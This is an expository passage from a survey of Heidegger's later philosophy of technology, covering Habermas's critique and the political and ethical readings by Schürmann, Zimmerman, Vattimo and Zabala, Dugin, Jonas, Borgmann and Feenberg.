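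Aristotle also had trouble explaining the motion of thrown stones. If a stone naturally moves down, it should drop as soon as it leaves the hand. He argued that the air keeps it moving, either by rushing round from the front to push it from behind or by carrying it along because the thrower has set the air moving too. But then it is unclear why the stone ever comes down. In the sixth century the commentator Philoponus asked whether the thrower might impart some motive power to the stone itself. In the Middle Ages Buridan observed that a ship keeps going for a long time after people stop towing it against the current, and that a sailor on deck feels no wind at his back, only the air resisting from the front. Medieval theories of impetus did not solve the problem either, and by Galileo's time it also mattered to gunners.

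Thrown stones helped bring down Aristotle's physics from inside the Greek world, though Kolb doesn't claim they did so on their own. On this point Aristotle was wrong, not the recipient of a different revelation of nature, and people found out by looking at things his theory was supposed to explain.

Kolb then defends Heidegger as far as he can. Heidegger could say that the theory of motion was only Aristotle's, and that the Greek understanding of Being lay deeper and left room for the atomists too. He could also say that Habermas misunderstands what a world is. Habermas thinks the background of our lives consists of beliefs that nobody happens to be questioning, any of which people can bring into the open and test. Heidegger used "world" to mean the web of relations through which things have meaning at all. A Greek temple made worshippers aware of the solidity of the earth without teaching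 them a proposition about it. Also, a true statement does not become false in another age merely because people then cannot check it.

But this defence has a drawback that leads Kolb to restate the objection. Kant thought that certain conditions make all experience possible, and because they are the same for everybody, we can learn nothing about any particular century from them. Hegel let the conditions vary from age to age but fitted the ages into a single pattern of development. Heidegger wants his understandings of Being to be beyond criticism, like Kant's conditions, and also to diagnose particular ages, like Hegel's, but he rejects an overall pattern. Kolb says he should therefore give up the idea that an understanding of Being comes first and that nothing people discover within it can overturn it.

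This dilemma is especially awkward for the concept of Gestell. If Heidegger means only that modern people can see anything as a resource, he is surely right, but the minister learns little about her dam from this. If he means that even the people who fish in the Rhine now encounter it as standing reserve, his claim is stronger, and they can tell him whether it is true. He made the stronger claim in Munich, and his reply about the holiday industry treated even a protest on the river's behalf as another instance of seeing the river as standing reserve.

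Kolb sides with Habermas only in part. He thinks Heidegger was right that every way of seeing things is limited, and that these limited views do not combine into a complete one. The villagers and the engineers may talk until they agree and still overlook something that none of them had words for.

### New words and old wrongs

Nikolas Kompridis starts from that last possibility in *Critique and Disclosure* (2006). After three years in Frankfurt, where he attended Habermas's research colloquium, he was convinced that Habermas had defined reason too narrowly. Habermas describes how people test norms but says little about how they come to see something as an issue. Yet Habermas himself writes that traditions now survive only if individuals are ready to criticise them and able to innovate. Kompridis thinks such innovation is as much an exercise of reason as testing norms is, and that Heidegger's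 idea of disclosure helps explain it.

He distinguishes the understanding of the world that people find themselves with from "reflective disclosure", his term for reopening and changing that understanding. In the 1970s, for instance, American feminists began to speak of "sexual harassment". Women had long experienced it, but many had taken it for bad luck or a private embarrassment. The phrase let them see it as a wrong they had in common. It did not prove any accusation. Courts still had to hear evidence, and the US Supreme Court recognised harassment as a form of discrimination in 1986, after years of legal argument.

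In a case like this, people who come to see things differently notice new reasons, and they can defend those reasons to people who haven't noticed them. If "standing reserve" worked in the same way, villagers could tell a power company that it was treating their valley as stock, the company could deny it, and both could point to what the company had done. Heidegger would then have contributed to normative politics by supplying a term.

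Kompridis also proposes a way to tell good disclosures from bad ones. A good one makes it easier for people to open up their world again, while a bad one hides the fact that it is only one way of seeing things. This standard draws on Heidegger's thought and is close to his complaint that Gestell hides the other ways of revealing. Heidegger could have used it to condemn his own appeal of November 1933, in which he told the Germans that only one answer was compatible with their existence.

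Kompridis's standard, openness to new ways of seeing, gives a minister little guidance. A company may be open to new ways of seeing a river and still take farmers' land, and objecting to that requires a norm about property or fairness. Kompridis accepts this and wants to combine Heidegger's insight with Habermas's. But he gets his standard by treating disclosure as something people do and can criticise, whereas Heidegger increasingly treated it as something that Being sends.

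### The Nazi episode as an explanation

Habermas seems to risk the fallacy of rejecting a belief merely because of its origin when he traces the history of Being to Heidegger's politics. He says that in 1933 Heidegger applied "Dasein", his word for the existence of an individual, to the German people. On Habermas's account, Heidegger had tied his philosophy to National Socialism and could not condemn the movement in plain moral terms without discrediting the philosophy too, so he attributed his mistake to Being. Habermas quotes a 1945 text in which Heidegger asks why those who saw everything coming in 1933 had not risen up at once, as if the guilt were mainly theirs.

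Habermas's biographical explanation is plausible, but some of the dates fit it poorly. Heidegger was already writing about the destiny of a community in 1927, and used the same word, *Geschick*, that he later used for the destining of Being. His essay "On the Essence of Truth", which describes error as a realm in which people stray, began as a 1930 lecture. Habermas replies in his notes that Heidegger still put the individual first in 1927, and that the lecture settles nothing because Heidegger revised it several times before publishing it in 1943. That is fair, but the explanation remains a suspicion, as Habermas himself calls it.

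On a careful reading, Habermas first argues that Heidegger's view of truth is wrong and only then asks how an able philosopher could have come to hold it, so he does not commit the genetic fallacy. In "Work and Weltanschauung", his foreword to the German edition of Victor Farías's book on Heidegger and Nazism, he asks whether political ideology affected the substance of the philosophy, and adds that historical research alone cannot answer this.

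Some of Habermas's allies have been less careful. Kompridis complains that critical theorists have used Heidegger's life as an ever-ready excuse for not reconsidering his ideas. But the link between his politics and his ideas can also be a reason to praise them. Thomson, in *Heidegger on Ontotheology*, traces Heidegger's political engagement to his view of what philosophy should do for the university, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, recommending the book, says that what was most original in the later thinking emerged from this "tragic involvement". Nicholls stresses that the aftermath of National Socialism deeply shaped Habermas's philosophy too, and nobody supposes that this counts against the idea that people should give reasons.

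### Technical and practical questions

Habermas set out his own view of technology in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), seventeen years before his lecture on Heidegger. He wrote the essay for the seventieth birthday of Marcuse, who had suggested that domination is part of the design of modern technology and that a free society might need a different kind of science. Habermas doubted this. He argued that people have to work on nature to live, and that technology extends what they have always done with their hands and eyes.

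Habermas thought the danger lay elsewhere, in experts and officials increasingly presenting practical questions as technical ones, so that citizens of modern states seem to have nothing left to decide. By practical questions he means questions about how people want to live together. Work follows technical rules, while life with other people depends on norms that they recognise. Someone who ignores a technical rule fails, but someone who ignores a norm may succeed completely. A builder who gets the concrete wrong ends up with a cracked wall, but he can put up an excellent wall on his neighbour's land. Engineering cannot show that he shouldn't have, because that is a practical question. Habermas's remedy is public discussion, free from domination, of what a society wants its technical power for.

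Heidegger feared in Messkirch that people would come to accept calculation as the only way of thinking, and Habermas has a similar fear. But Habermas can say who should do what about it. He asks officials to stop hiding political choices behind expertise, and citizens to insist on making those choices. Hydrologists can tell the minister how high a dam must be, but everyone who would have to live with the result should help decide whether to flood the valley. The farmers' objections count even if they don't understand the hydrology. Critics can also argue against his proposal, for example by showing that public hearings only delay dams and save no one's land.

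Technical and practical questions are harder to separate than Habermas suggests. If the hydrologists' cost model prices fish at zero, they have answered a practical question without noticing. Habermas later decided that some techniques, such as genetically engineering children, raise moral problems of their own. Even a perfectly fair discussion may go wrong in the way that worried Heidegger, because everyone in the hall could speak freely and still take it for granted that a river is a supply of something.

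### Which steps survive

The step about truth holds in the form Kolb gave it. Heidegger cannot use Gestell to diagnose the present and also protect that diagnosis from everything people in the present might say. His devaluation of argument fails for the reason given in his own 1939 lecture, and the Black Notebooks have strengthened the step about abandoned questions since 1985. These three steps are enough to support the charge that Heidegger's later philosophy, as he left it, supplies no standard anyone could use in public. He himself admitted that it gives no practical guidance.

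Habermas overstated the rest of his objection. Heidegger had the means to distinguish humanism from racism but neglected them, which is a serious failing, though not the one Habermas alleged. In his texts on technology, Heidegger discourages people from trying to control the course of the age, but he does not tell them to obey. His involvement with Nazism may explain how he reached this view, but the case against the view does not depend on that history.

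A follower of Heidegger could therefore meet most of Habermas's objection by giving up the claim that an understanding of Being comes first and that no one living under it can correct it. She could keep the concept of the standing reserve, the warning about calculation and even releasement, but she would have to defend them as anyone else defends their ideas.

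## Anarchist, ecological and far-right uses of Heidegger

Since the 1970s an anarchist, several ecologists, two communists and a far-right Russian ideologue have drawn conflicting political conclusions from Heidegger's later philosophy. These conflicts seem to support Habermas's suspicion that readers can fill that philosophy with whatever politics suits the mood of the time, but people also misread philosophers who take definite positions. Whether the fault lies with Heidegger or with his readers depends on which steps they took from him, which they added, and whether anything he wrote counts against their conclusions.

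### One highest principle at a time

Reiner Schürmann's anarchist use of Heidegger is the most thorough of the three. *Heidegger On Being And Acting* (Schürmann, 1987) starts from the claim that nearly all Western philosophers decide what people ought to do by first looking for something beyond dispute and then deriving rules of action from it. The starting point has changed over time, from God for medieval theologians to the happiness of the greatest number for utilitarians, but the derivation always works the same way. According to *Heidegger, the First True Anarchist?*, Schürmann, a former Dominican, mostly refused to write in his native German and preferred French. The first version of his book came out in Paris in 1982.

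Schürmann calls such a starting point an epochal principle. It both explains why things are as they are (in Latin, a *principium*) and has the authority to command (a *princeps*). His example is the Inca empire, where the emperor held the authority to command and the decimal system explained how society was organised. Officials supervised groups of ten, fifty, a hundred and up to ten thousand families, and one chronicler listed ten classes of men and ten of women. Officials used the same system to assign young women to husbands, and choosing one's own was punishable by death. After the Christian conquest, nobody had a duty to sacrifice llamas any more, because the order behind the duty had gone.

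Few societies have been this orderly. In medieval Europe, popes and emperors fought for centuries over who had higher authority although both sides believed in God, so a shared principle evidently did not settle whom people should obey.

Schürmann quotes Heidegger's claim that the Ideas, God, the moral law, progress and the happiness of the greatest number "lose their constructive force". He argues that Gestell, though it looks like a successor to these principles, cannot justify action as they did. Each earlier principle justified what people did by something higher, but under Gestell there is nothing higher, and people order energy so that they can order more things. He concludes that technology controls people more tightly than any earlier principle did, but also exposes the lack of any ground for that control, so people might stop looking for a highest principle altogether.

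Schürmann calls this a hypothesis, and it has to be treated as one, because there is evidence against it. The German constitution still begins with human dignity, and Iran's rulers still govern in the name of God. Schürmann would have to call these remnants of a dying order, but he doesn't say how many such cases would show that the order is alive.

He uses "anarchy" to mean a condition in which no such principle governs, not disorder. Anarchy, he writes, is "absence of rule, but not absence of rules". People who speak a language, for example, follow thousands of rules that nobody derived from a supreme one. He also distances himself from the classic anarchists Proudhon and Bakunin, who in his view wanted to replace the power of rulers with the power of reason and so only exchanged one principle for another.

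### Acting "without why"

Aristotle begins his *Nicomachean Ethics* by saying that every art, inquiry and action seems to aim at some good. Schürmann, following Heidegger, thinks that Aristotle got this idea from how things are made. A carpenter must have the table in mind before he picks the wood, so the goal governs everything he does. Philosophers then applied the pattern to thinking and to life with other people, but Schürmann thinks it belongs only in production.

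To act "without why" is to act without needing a purpose. Silesius's rose blooms in this way, even though a botanist can explain that the plant flowers in order to seed. Schürmann adds Eckhart's answer for a person who acts from his own ground: "I do it because I do it." Much of ordinary life is like this. A woman who sits with a dying friend isn't trying to produce anything, and asking what she hopes to achieve would misunderstand her.

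Politics fits the description less well. Villagers who block the road to a dam site want to stop the dam, and if the blockade fails they will try something else. Schürmann could answer that the villagers are partly engaged in production and may therefore have goals. But the same is true of nearly everyone in politics, since governments build hospitals and collect taxes to pay for them.

Schürmann admits that someone is bound to ask about the state, property, defence and the highways, and that at this point "Heidegger makes himself scarce". But he argues that Heidegger was consistent in giving *Der Spiegel* no answer about political systems, because he would have needed a principle to rank them. In a later reply to critics, *Only Proteus Can Save Us Now*, Schürmann says that philosophers used to be mankind's foremost civil servants, experts in finding ultimate foundations for knowledge and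 action, and that Heidegger does not fit this portrait. That may excuse Heidegger from designing a state, but people still have to make practical political decisions, such as where to build highways.

### Releasement as a condition of thinking

Schürmann calls releasement a "practical a priori", a way of living that people must take up before they can think about Being. This reverses the order most philosophers have assumed, in which people first find out what is true and then act on it. His model is again Eckhart, who told his listeners that nobody could understand detachment without being detached.

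Schürmann's general idea, that "man thinks as he acts", is sensible. A manager who has rated her staff by output for twenty years may readily agree that people are not stock and still see them as figures. If she worked beside them for a few months, that statement might begin to mean something to her.

Schürmann also insists that the change has to be collective. One speaker cannot reform the grammar of a language, and nobody can free a river from the companies, laws and prices that make it a supply of power by adopting an inner attitude. Releasement, he says, "must be the attitude of an age". This adds a good deal to the Messkirch speech, in which Heidegger recommended a mostly inward freedom. At least on Schürmann's reading, it also answers the charge that Heidegger urges inaction, because people are to work together in public against every remnant of rule by principle.

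But if only those who practise releasement can understand it, they can dismiss any critic as someone who has not practised enough. Eckhart told listeners who didn't understand him not to worry about it. That was kind from a preacher, but a political movement that said the same to its opponents would be more harmful. Practice may be necessary to know what releasement is like, but outsiders can still see when it harms the people who practise it.

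### What Schürmann rules out and what he leaves open

Schürmann does rule out governing in the name of a final ground, whether God, race, the nation or the laws of history. He says that deriving law from a leader who is constantly present to his people would be "the most blatant relapse" into the old pattern. He can therefore use terms from Heidegger's later work to explain why Heidegger should not have called the Führer Germany's law in 1933. He also speaks well of the few direct democracies in modern history, in which people renewed their laws by deliberating more or less daily.

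Schürmann goes much too far when he adds that oppression will become impossible once the principles have withered. He assumes that people dominate one another only because principles have dominated them, and he offers no evidence for this. A warlord who takes a farmer's grain at gunpoint claims no ultimate ground, and neither does a company that floods a valley for profit. The farmer and the villagers may well appeal to their rights, which look much like the principles Schürmann wants to dismantle, so a ban on final grounds may weaken the victims before it weakens their oppressors.

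Schürmann's account of responsibility has a similar effect. Responsibility usually means being ready to answer for what one has done, to a court, a voter or one's conscience. Schürmann traces this idea to bookkeeping and proposes instead that responsible people respond to the way things come to presence in their age. Irresponsibility then means insisting on permanence, a charge he applies to "any entity and any act" that does so. He has thrones and dogmas in mind, but the description also fits a family that refuses to leave the valley where it has always fished. By the same standard, the developer who wants them to move with the times looks fairly responsible.

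Schürmann chooses an unfortunate word when he writes that action should become "obedient (*hörig*)" to the changing constellations of presence, because in Munich Heidegger had contrasted the free listener with the *Höriger*, the bondsman. Schürmann leaves people a choice between going along with these changes and resisting them, and he demands no obedience to any person. But someone who chooses to go along must first know which way the age is moving, which many Germans thought they knew in 1933.

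Schürmann asks everyone to help dismantle what remains of rule by principle, and everyone may take part in the deliberation that follows. Historians can dispute his sequence of principles, but the shift itself is harder to object to, because he describes the decisions that separate one age from another as "non-human", and nobody has a say in those. He says that Heidegger left the drafting of a programme to others, and he declines to propose categories for action because he finds no basis for them in Heidegger. He therefore offers anarchists no guidance on practical questions such as whether to abolish the police or how to share out a harvest. Krummel, in *From Principial Theoria to Anarchic Praxis*, accordingly treats the relation between this anarchy of Being and political anarchism as a separate question.

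### Habermas's answer

Habermas knew this reading when he wrote his lecture on Heidegger. He grants that an anarchist refusal is one possible way to fill the empty formula, but objects to how arbitrary the choice is. His note to the passage names Schürmann, cites the French edition of the book, and lists what Schürmann expects to change after the end of metaphysics, including a loss of interest in the future of mankind. Habermas reports this last point fairly, since Schürmann himself speaks of "a certain disinterest" in that future, but doesn't say where Schürmann's argument goes wrong.

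Heidegger's later texts support the anarchist reading better than the submissive one, so calling the anarchist reading arbitrary is too strong. He argued that every final ground belongs to a metaphysics that is coming to an end, and this counts against a Führer far more than against a village assembly.

Schürmann's result depends partly on his method, however. He reads Heidegger backwards, from the last writings to the first, and concedes that someone who reads forwards may find a few texts that idealise unity. He also uses the name "Heidegger" for a set of texts and their internal rules, and admits that he may be taking them in a direction Heidegger himself would not have wanted. Even some of the late texts don't fit his reading. The interview in which Heidegger reserved a special task for the Germans dates from 1966, four years after the lecture "Time and Being", on which Schürmann relies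 for the final form of Heidegger's thought.

Schürmann's argument also applies to Habermas. He lists the ideal consensus of Karl-Otto Apel, Habermas's colleague and ally, alongside the heavenly kingdom as one of the focal points that philosophers have set up for action. If Schürmann is right, people who ask for reasons that everyone could accept are still looking for a final ground. But an agreement that anyone may reopen hardly counts as a final ground. The daily deliberation that Schürmann admires also needs rules of the same sort, about who may speak and whether the others have to listen.

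### Deep ecology and Zimmerman's retraction

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss introduced the term "deep ecology" in the early 1970s. He contrasted it with a shallow ecology that fights pollution mainly for the sake of people in rich countries. The platform he drew up with George Sessions in 1984 begins with the claim that non-human life has value in itself, whatever its use to human beings.

The American philosopher Michael Zimmerman at first saw Heidegger as an ally. His 1983 article "Toward a Heideggerean Ethos for Radical Environmentalism" argued that granting rights to animals and rivers would only extend a human-centred way of thinking, and that people needed a new way of living that let things be. Zimmerman took the criticism of mastery and the idea of letting be from Heidegger, but the environmental movement and its aim of protecting living things from destruction had other origins.

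Ten years later, Zimmerman withdrew the alliance in "Rethinking the Heidegger–Deep Ecology Relationship". New evidence about Heidegger's Nazism had prompted him to reconsider, but he also gave philosophical reasons. Deep ecologists generally believe that humanity can develop a wider sense of kinship with nature, whereas Heidegger rejected such stories of progress. Heidegger's texts support the retraction. He opposes talk of values in the "Letter on Humanism", so he can't be a source for the first point of the platform. He also says there that an abyss separates human beings from other living creatures.

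French critics of technology borrowed more selectively from Heidegger. Flipo (2014), in *Heidegger et les critiques de la technique*, defends them against the philosopher Luc Ferry, who had linked their criticism to Nazism. Flipo says they adopted Heidegger's description of nature as stock and his demand to reopen the question of what technology is for. Few of them followed Heidegger into purely poetic thinking with no political prospects. They asked instead which technologies a society should choose. Alain Gras, for instance, complains that people in the nineteenth century chose the power of fire when other paths were open. Asking which technologies to choose is an important addition to Heidegger, because his concept of Gestell doesn't help with that choice. It also lets engineers and voters dispute the critics' claims, for example by showing that the other paths would have left more people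 without enough heat.

### Hermeneutic communism

In *Hermeneutic Communism* (2011), Gianni Vattimo and Santiago Zabala start from the same criticism of final grounds as Schürmann, and they title one chapter "Interpretation as Anarchy". They argue that people who claim to describe the world as it is usually speak for those doing well in it, while those doing badly have every reason to insist that the description is only an interpretation. They therefore favour a "weak" communism that gives up violent revolution and the ideal of unlimited development. They saw promising examples in Latin America's elected left-wing governments, including Hugo Chávez's in Venezuela.

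Vattimo and Zabala get their suspicion of anyone who claims to possess the final truth from Heidegger, but not their preference for the weak. A mine owner can agree that everything is interpretation and still prefer his own. To side with the miners against him, Vattimo and Zabala need a norm of equality, which they take from Marx and, in Vattimo's case, also from Christianity.

Heidegger praised Marx in the "Letter" for recognising how estranged modern people are, but he also counted communism among the forms of technological rule. Vattimo and Zabala partly accommodate this view by dropping the ideal of development. This makes Venezuela an odd model for them, since Chávez paid for his social programmes by selling oil. Their position is at least easy to dispute, because they address voters and governments and anyone can examine what happened to the Venezuelan poor.

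### Dugin

Alexander Dugin (born 1962) is a far-right Russian writer who wants Russia to lead a revolt against the liberal West. In *The Fourth Political Theory* (2009), he says that liberalism centred on the individual, communism on class, and fascism on the race or the state, and that all three have failed. His fourth theory centres on Dasein, Heidegger's word for human existence. He says that each people or civilisation has its own Dasein and its own truth, and he expects a new beginning of history in which Russia plays a leading part.

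Dugin can cite Heidegger in support of part of his position. Heidegger wrote of "another beginning" after Western metaphysics, and in 1933 he applied the word Dasein to the German people. In notes from about 1939 he wrote that the future of the earth lay in a Russian essence that had not yet become free. Dugin himself adds the division of mankind into closed civilisations, a programme for a Eurasian power bloc, and the leap from a people's way of existing to a state's right to act for that people.

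Other passages are a serious obstacle to Dugin's use of Heidegger. In the "Letter", Heidegger says that every nationalism is a form of the human self-assertion he wants to overcome, and that internationalism only enlarges it. In a text that Schürmann quotes, he lists the man who "wills himself as a people" and "breeds himself as a race" among the products of planetary technology. Dugin also does not share Heidegger's view that any reversal must come from the European tradition.

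Dugin calls on peoples rather than individuals to decide how to live. On his view, a Russian who appealed to individual rights against her government would be using a concept foreign to her people, so her objection would carry little weight. The people now fill the role of the highest principle, as other things did before, so Schürmann's argument about such principles applies unchanged.

### Whether Heidegger's text can settle the quarrel

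Rival parties have claimed other philosophers too. Both Lenin and the peaceful social democrats quoted Marx, and nobody infers from this that he had no definite views. In the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels called for the forcible overthrow of existing conditions, but in a speech in Amsterdam in 1872 Marx said that workers in England and America might succeed peacefully. Lenin replied in 1917 that these countries had since acquired the armies and bureaucracies that made a peaceful route impossible. He may have been wrong, but the dispute was now about conditions in those countries, which both sides could investigate.

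Heidegger's texts give readers some grounds for rejecting particular political uses of his philosophy, so it cannot support just any politics. Zimmerman gave up his own use of Heidegger after comparing it with the texts, which would make no sense if every use were equally good. The later writings also count against breeding programmes, the conquest of nature and, if Schürmann is right, every leader who claims to embody a final truth.

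Each of these readers had to bring in a norm to decide whose side to take, whether it was the value of living things, the claims of the poor or the mission of a people. Schürmann brought in the fewest norms and so had the least to say about what to do. These readers can't settle their differences by investigation, as Lenin and his opponents could at least try to, because Heidegger names no facts that would support one of these norms over another.

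The exclusions are also easy to evade. Dugin says he opposes mastery, but he means Western mastery, and he has supported Russia's war against Ukraine throughout. A reader can quote the "Letter" against his nationalism, but explaining what is wrong with shelling a Ukrainian town requires a norm against killing its inhabitants, which the reader must find elsewhere.

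## Standards added by Jonas, Borgmann and Feenberg

Hans Jonas, Albert Borgmann and Andrew Feenberg also start from something like Heidegger's account of technology, but they go on to say what people should and should not build. Jonas wanted governments to forbid technologies that might end or deform human life. Borgmann wanted governments to favour work and pastimes that bring people together. Feenberg wants the people who live with a technology to help design it. Each of them needs a standard for these judgments, and its source matters because if Heidegger's later philosophy already contained one, Habermas was wrong to say that it supplies none.

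### Living by the human essence

Plunkett makes the best case that Heidegger had a standard. Following the Heidegger scholar Julian Young, Plunkett separates two senses of "dwelling" in Heidegger's postwar writing. In the first sense, all human beings dwell because they live in a world whose meaning they did not choose, which Heidegger considers part of being human. In the second, fuller sense, people dwell when they live in a way that acknowledges this, and so spare and look after the things around them. Modern technology prevents this fuller dwelling, because people who see things only as resources don't notice that this is one way of seeing among several.

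Heidegger can therefore complain both that technology stops rivers from being rivers and that it stops people from being what they are. Plunkett argues that the complaint about people is more basic. If someone asked Heidegger why anyone should dwell, his final answer would be that human beings should live in accord with their own essence. This is a standard of a kind, since a way of life can fail to meet it.

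Being true to one's own nature seems a strange reason for protecting a river. A man who visits his sick sister for that reason overlooks that she is herself a reason to visit. But Heidegger can reply that people's reason for taking up a way of life need not be what motivates them once they live that way. Someone may become a nurse because the work suits her and still get up at night for the patient's sake. Plunkett quotes Heidegger as saying that the care he has in mind is for beings as a whole, not just human beings.

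It is harder to see why the human essence should determine what anyone ought to do. A knife that doesn't cut is a bad knife because people make knives to cut with, but Heidegger doesn't say that anyone made human beings for a purpose. As far as we know, only humans write ransom notes, so an activity isn't worth doing just because it is unique to humans.

Plunkett argues that Heidegger faces a problem whichever way he means "essence". If he means how human beings understand themselves in a particular world, people in other worlds will have other standards, and he must give them a reason to prefer his. If he means something true of human beings in every age, he must explain how a thinker who always sees things from within one age could discover it. Even then, Plunkett points out, Heidegger would need a separate argument to get from what people are to how they should live.

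On Plunkett's reading, people today also can't decide to dwell in the fuller sense, because that would take a new understanding of the world, which they can only receive. A minister who accepted the standard therefore could not adopt it as a policy. Jonas, Borgmann and Feenberg, by contrast, all ask for things that somebody could start doing.

### Jonas and the bad forecast

Jonas (1903–1993) studied with Heidegger in the 1920s, left Germany in 1933 and fought against it in the British army. The Nazis murdered his mother at Auschwitz. In a 1964 lecture to theologians at Drew University in New Jersey, he said that Hitler's rise had also appeared as a call of destiny, and that Heidegger's thought had never offered a norm for deciding how to answer such calls. Jonas thus made the charge that Heidegger supplies no standards two decades before Habermas's lecture.

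Jonas offered a norm in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that earlier moralists wrote about how to treat neighbours and fellow citizens, and could take the survival of nature and mankind for granted because nobody had the power to threaten either. People can now damage the whole living world for centuries, so Jonas proposed a new imperative, that the effects of our actions must be compatible with the continuance of genuine human life. He included "genuine" because he feared genetic manipulation as well as extinction. Heidegger had voiced a similar fear in Messkirch.

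Nobody can know the effects of a new technology a hundred years ahead, so the imperative is of little use without a way to handle uncertainty. Jonas's answer was to give bad forecasts priority over good ones when the stakes are high enough. He had two main reasons. First, evolution works in small steps and can tolerate many mistakes, while engineers take large steps quickly, and what they build soon becomes hard to undo. Second, he thought that nobody may gamble with what belongs to others. No generation owns the existence of mankind, so none may risk it, however great the possible benefit.

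People can follow this rule only if they take bad forecasts seriously, so Jonas recommended cultivating fear. He thought we often find out what we value by imagining its loss, just as people realize how much they value their eyesight when they imagine going blind.

Heidegger could not have supplied this rule, because weighing forecasts is clearly calculative thinking, and he feared its dominance more than he feared nuclear war. Jonas put the survival of mankind first, because people must exist to recover their essence.

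Jonas saw that he had to justify the imperative, and he tried to justify it from biology. Even the simplest organism works to keep itself alive, so purposes exist in nature before any human being has a plan. He held that it is better for purposes to exist than not, and that human beings, as the only creatures who can take responsibility for preserving them, have a duty to ensure that creatures capable of responsibility continue to exist. His best example is a newborn baby. He thought that anyone who sees how helpless it is also sees that they ought to care for it.

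Jonas's example of the baby is powerful, but it doesn't establish a duty to ensure that humanity continues. A living baby has a claim on us, but people who will never be born have no claim to be born. Jonas admitted this and said that the duty is owed to the idea of humanity. The malaria parasite also has purposes, yet few people think this gives us a duty to ensure its survival. Still, a biologist or a philosopher can challenge the premises of Jonas's argument one at a time, whereas Heidegger offers no such premises for living by the human essence.

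A well-known weakness of Jonas's rule about forecasts is that forbidding a technology can also lead to disaster. A government that closed its nuclear power stations for fear of an accident might burn more coal and make dangerous warming more likely, so there would be a bad forecast for either choice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to precautionary rules in general. Jonas can answer it only by comparing how likely and how large the two disasters are, which is the calculation his rule was meant to avoid.

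Germany's clean-air law of 1974 required the operators of industrial plants to take precautions (*Vorsorge*) against pollution five years before Jonas's book appeared. The dates therefore don't support the common description of Jonas as the father of the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it. His book sold very well in Germany, though, and probably helped to make such laws seem morally serious as well as prudent.

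The legal principle also differs from Jonas's. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off "cost-effective" measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. Under that wording, a finance ministry can still weigh costs. Jonas would not have weighed them at all where the existence of mankind was at stake, but he had much less to say about smaller dangers. An ordinary dam threatens only a valley, so a minister cannot use his imperative to decide whether to build one.

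Jonas addressed his demands mainly to governments, and he was uneasy about democracy. Voters would have to give up comforts for people who can't vote, and he doubted that they would. In the 1979 book he considered whether a well-informed and well-meaning tyranny might do better. He did not recommend one, and he thought communist states were too attached to their own promises of abundance to be good candidates. But letting an elite decide which fears to act on excludes the people who might tell it that its fears are misplaced.

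### Borgmann's hearth

Albert Borgmann (1937–2023) was born in Freiburg and taught philosophy at the University of Montana. His main book, *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), focuses on the comfort technology provides rather than the catastrophes it might cause. He used the term "device paradigm" for the way modern devices split what used to be one thing into a product and the machinery that delivers it.

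Borgmann's best example is heating. A wood stove gave a family warmth, but people had to cut the wood, carry it in, and light the fire before the others got up. The rest of the house was cold, so the family spent the evening in the same room. Central heating provides only the warmth. It heats the whole house immediately, without skill or danger, and nobody needs to understand the furnace in the cellar. The family can now spend the evening in separate rooms and very often does.

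Borgmann called the stove a focal thing, after the Latin word *focus*, which means hearth. A focal practice is a regular and skilled commitment to such a thing, like cooking dinner every night, playing the violin or running. He wanted people to keep some part of life in which they do things together for their own sake, and to use devices where these help, as good running shoes help a runner. He did not think that people should go back to heating with wood. On his account, though, a microwaved meal in front of the television replaces a focal practice.

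This test distinguishes one modern product from another, which Heidegger's concept of Gestell does not do. It draws partly on Heidegger's lectures "The Thing" and "Building Dwelling Thinking", which describe how a wine jug or a stone bridge gathers the life of a place around it. Hubert Dreyfus and Charles Spinosa report in *Highway bridges and feasts* (1997; reprinted in Dreyfus and Wrathall, *Art, Poetry, and Technology*, 2002) that Borgmann found Heidegger's search for such things in pre-technological corners of the world "misleading and dispiriting". Borgmann instead used activities that people in Montana could do after work as his examples.

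Borgmann introduces a standard when he claims that an engaged life is better than a comfortable one. The hardships of cooking over a fire count against this claim. The World Health Organization attributes roughly three million deaths a year to smoke from cooking fires and simple stoves. Carrying wood and cooking from scratch also took up most of many women's days, and a woman who did this work alone while her husband rested was not enjoying a focal practice. Borgmann can grant all this and say that the dinner table is worth keeping once people share the work. But then he is judging partly by fairness between husband and wife, a standard that does not come from his account of the hearth.

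Borgmann did not claim he could prove that focal practices are better. Someone who loves running, for example, can only describe what it is like and invite others to try it. He thought public debate should have room for such testimony alongside science and the law. The claim is open to challenge, since others may try running and hate it, but their dislike doesn't refute the first runner's experience.

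Borgmann's proposals for public policy follow from this. He argued that governments already favour one way of living, even when they claim to leave that choice to citizens. A city that builds motorways and shopping centres makes driving and shopping easy and an evening stroll to the square difficult. In the 1984 book he proposed dividing the economy. Large automated industries would go on making standard goods cheaply, and the state would use taxes and credits to support local, labour-intensive work in fields such as food, furniture, health care and education.

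Liberals will object that the state should not pick a way of life for people. A novelist who heats up a frozen dinner to get back to her desk may ask why her taxes should subsidise somebody else's carpentry. Borgmann replies that her taxes already pay for motorways. His reply shows that neutrality is hard to achieve, but not that carpentry deserves the money. At least she can put her question to a town council and vote on the answer.

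Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, objects that Borgmann judged some technologies too quickly. Borgmann had written that people who communicate by computer turn each other into something they can switch on and off like a tap. In 1995 Feenberg studied an online group for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the body. About 500 patients and carers read the messages, and a few dozen wrote them. They discussed dependence, dying and sex more frankly than many could have in person, and they sent a list of their priorities to the national society for the disease. Most of them could not have met in any other way. By Borgmann's own test, the group looks like a focal practice made possible by a device.

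### Dreyfus and Spinosa on the motorway

Borgmann thought devices could support a focal practice but not be the centre of one. Dreyfus and Spinosa disagree in *Highway bridges and feasts*. They build on a passage in "Building Dwelling Thinking" in which Heidegger lists bridges from different ages, including an old stone bridge that carries harvest wagons and one that leads from a castle to a cathedral square. The last is a motorway bridge, "paced as calculated for maximum yield", which he says also gathers things around it in its own way.

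Dreyfus and Spinosa imagine a driver on an interchange outside Freiburg, heading to a meeting in town. It is a sunny day, so he takes the exit for Lake Constance and phones the others to meet him there. He enjoys having so many places he could go. Dreyfus and Spinosa see nothing wrong with this, provided that he also lives in other ways at times, for instance by taking the back roads on holiday or writing to a friend with a fountain pen, because someone who moves between several ways of living knows that none of them is the only one.

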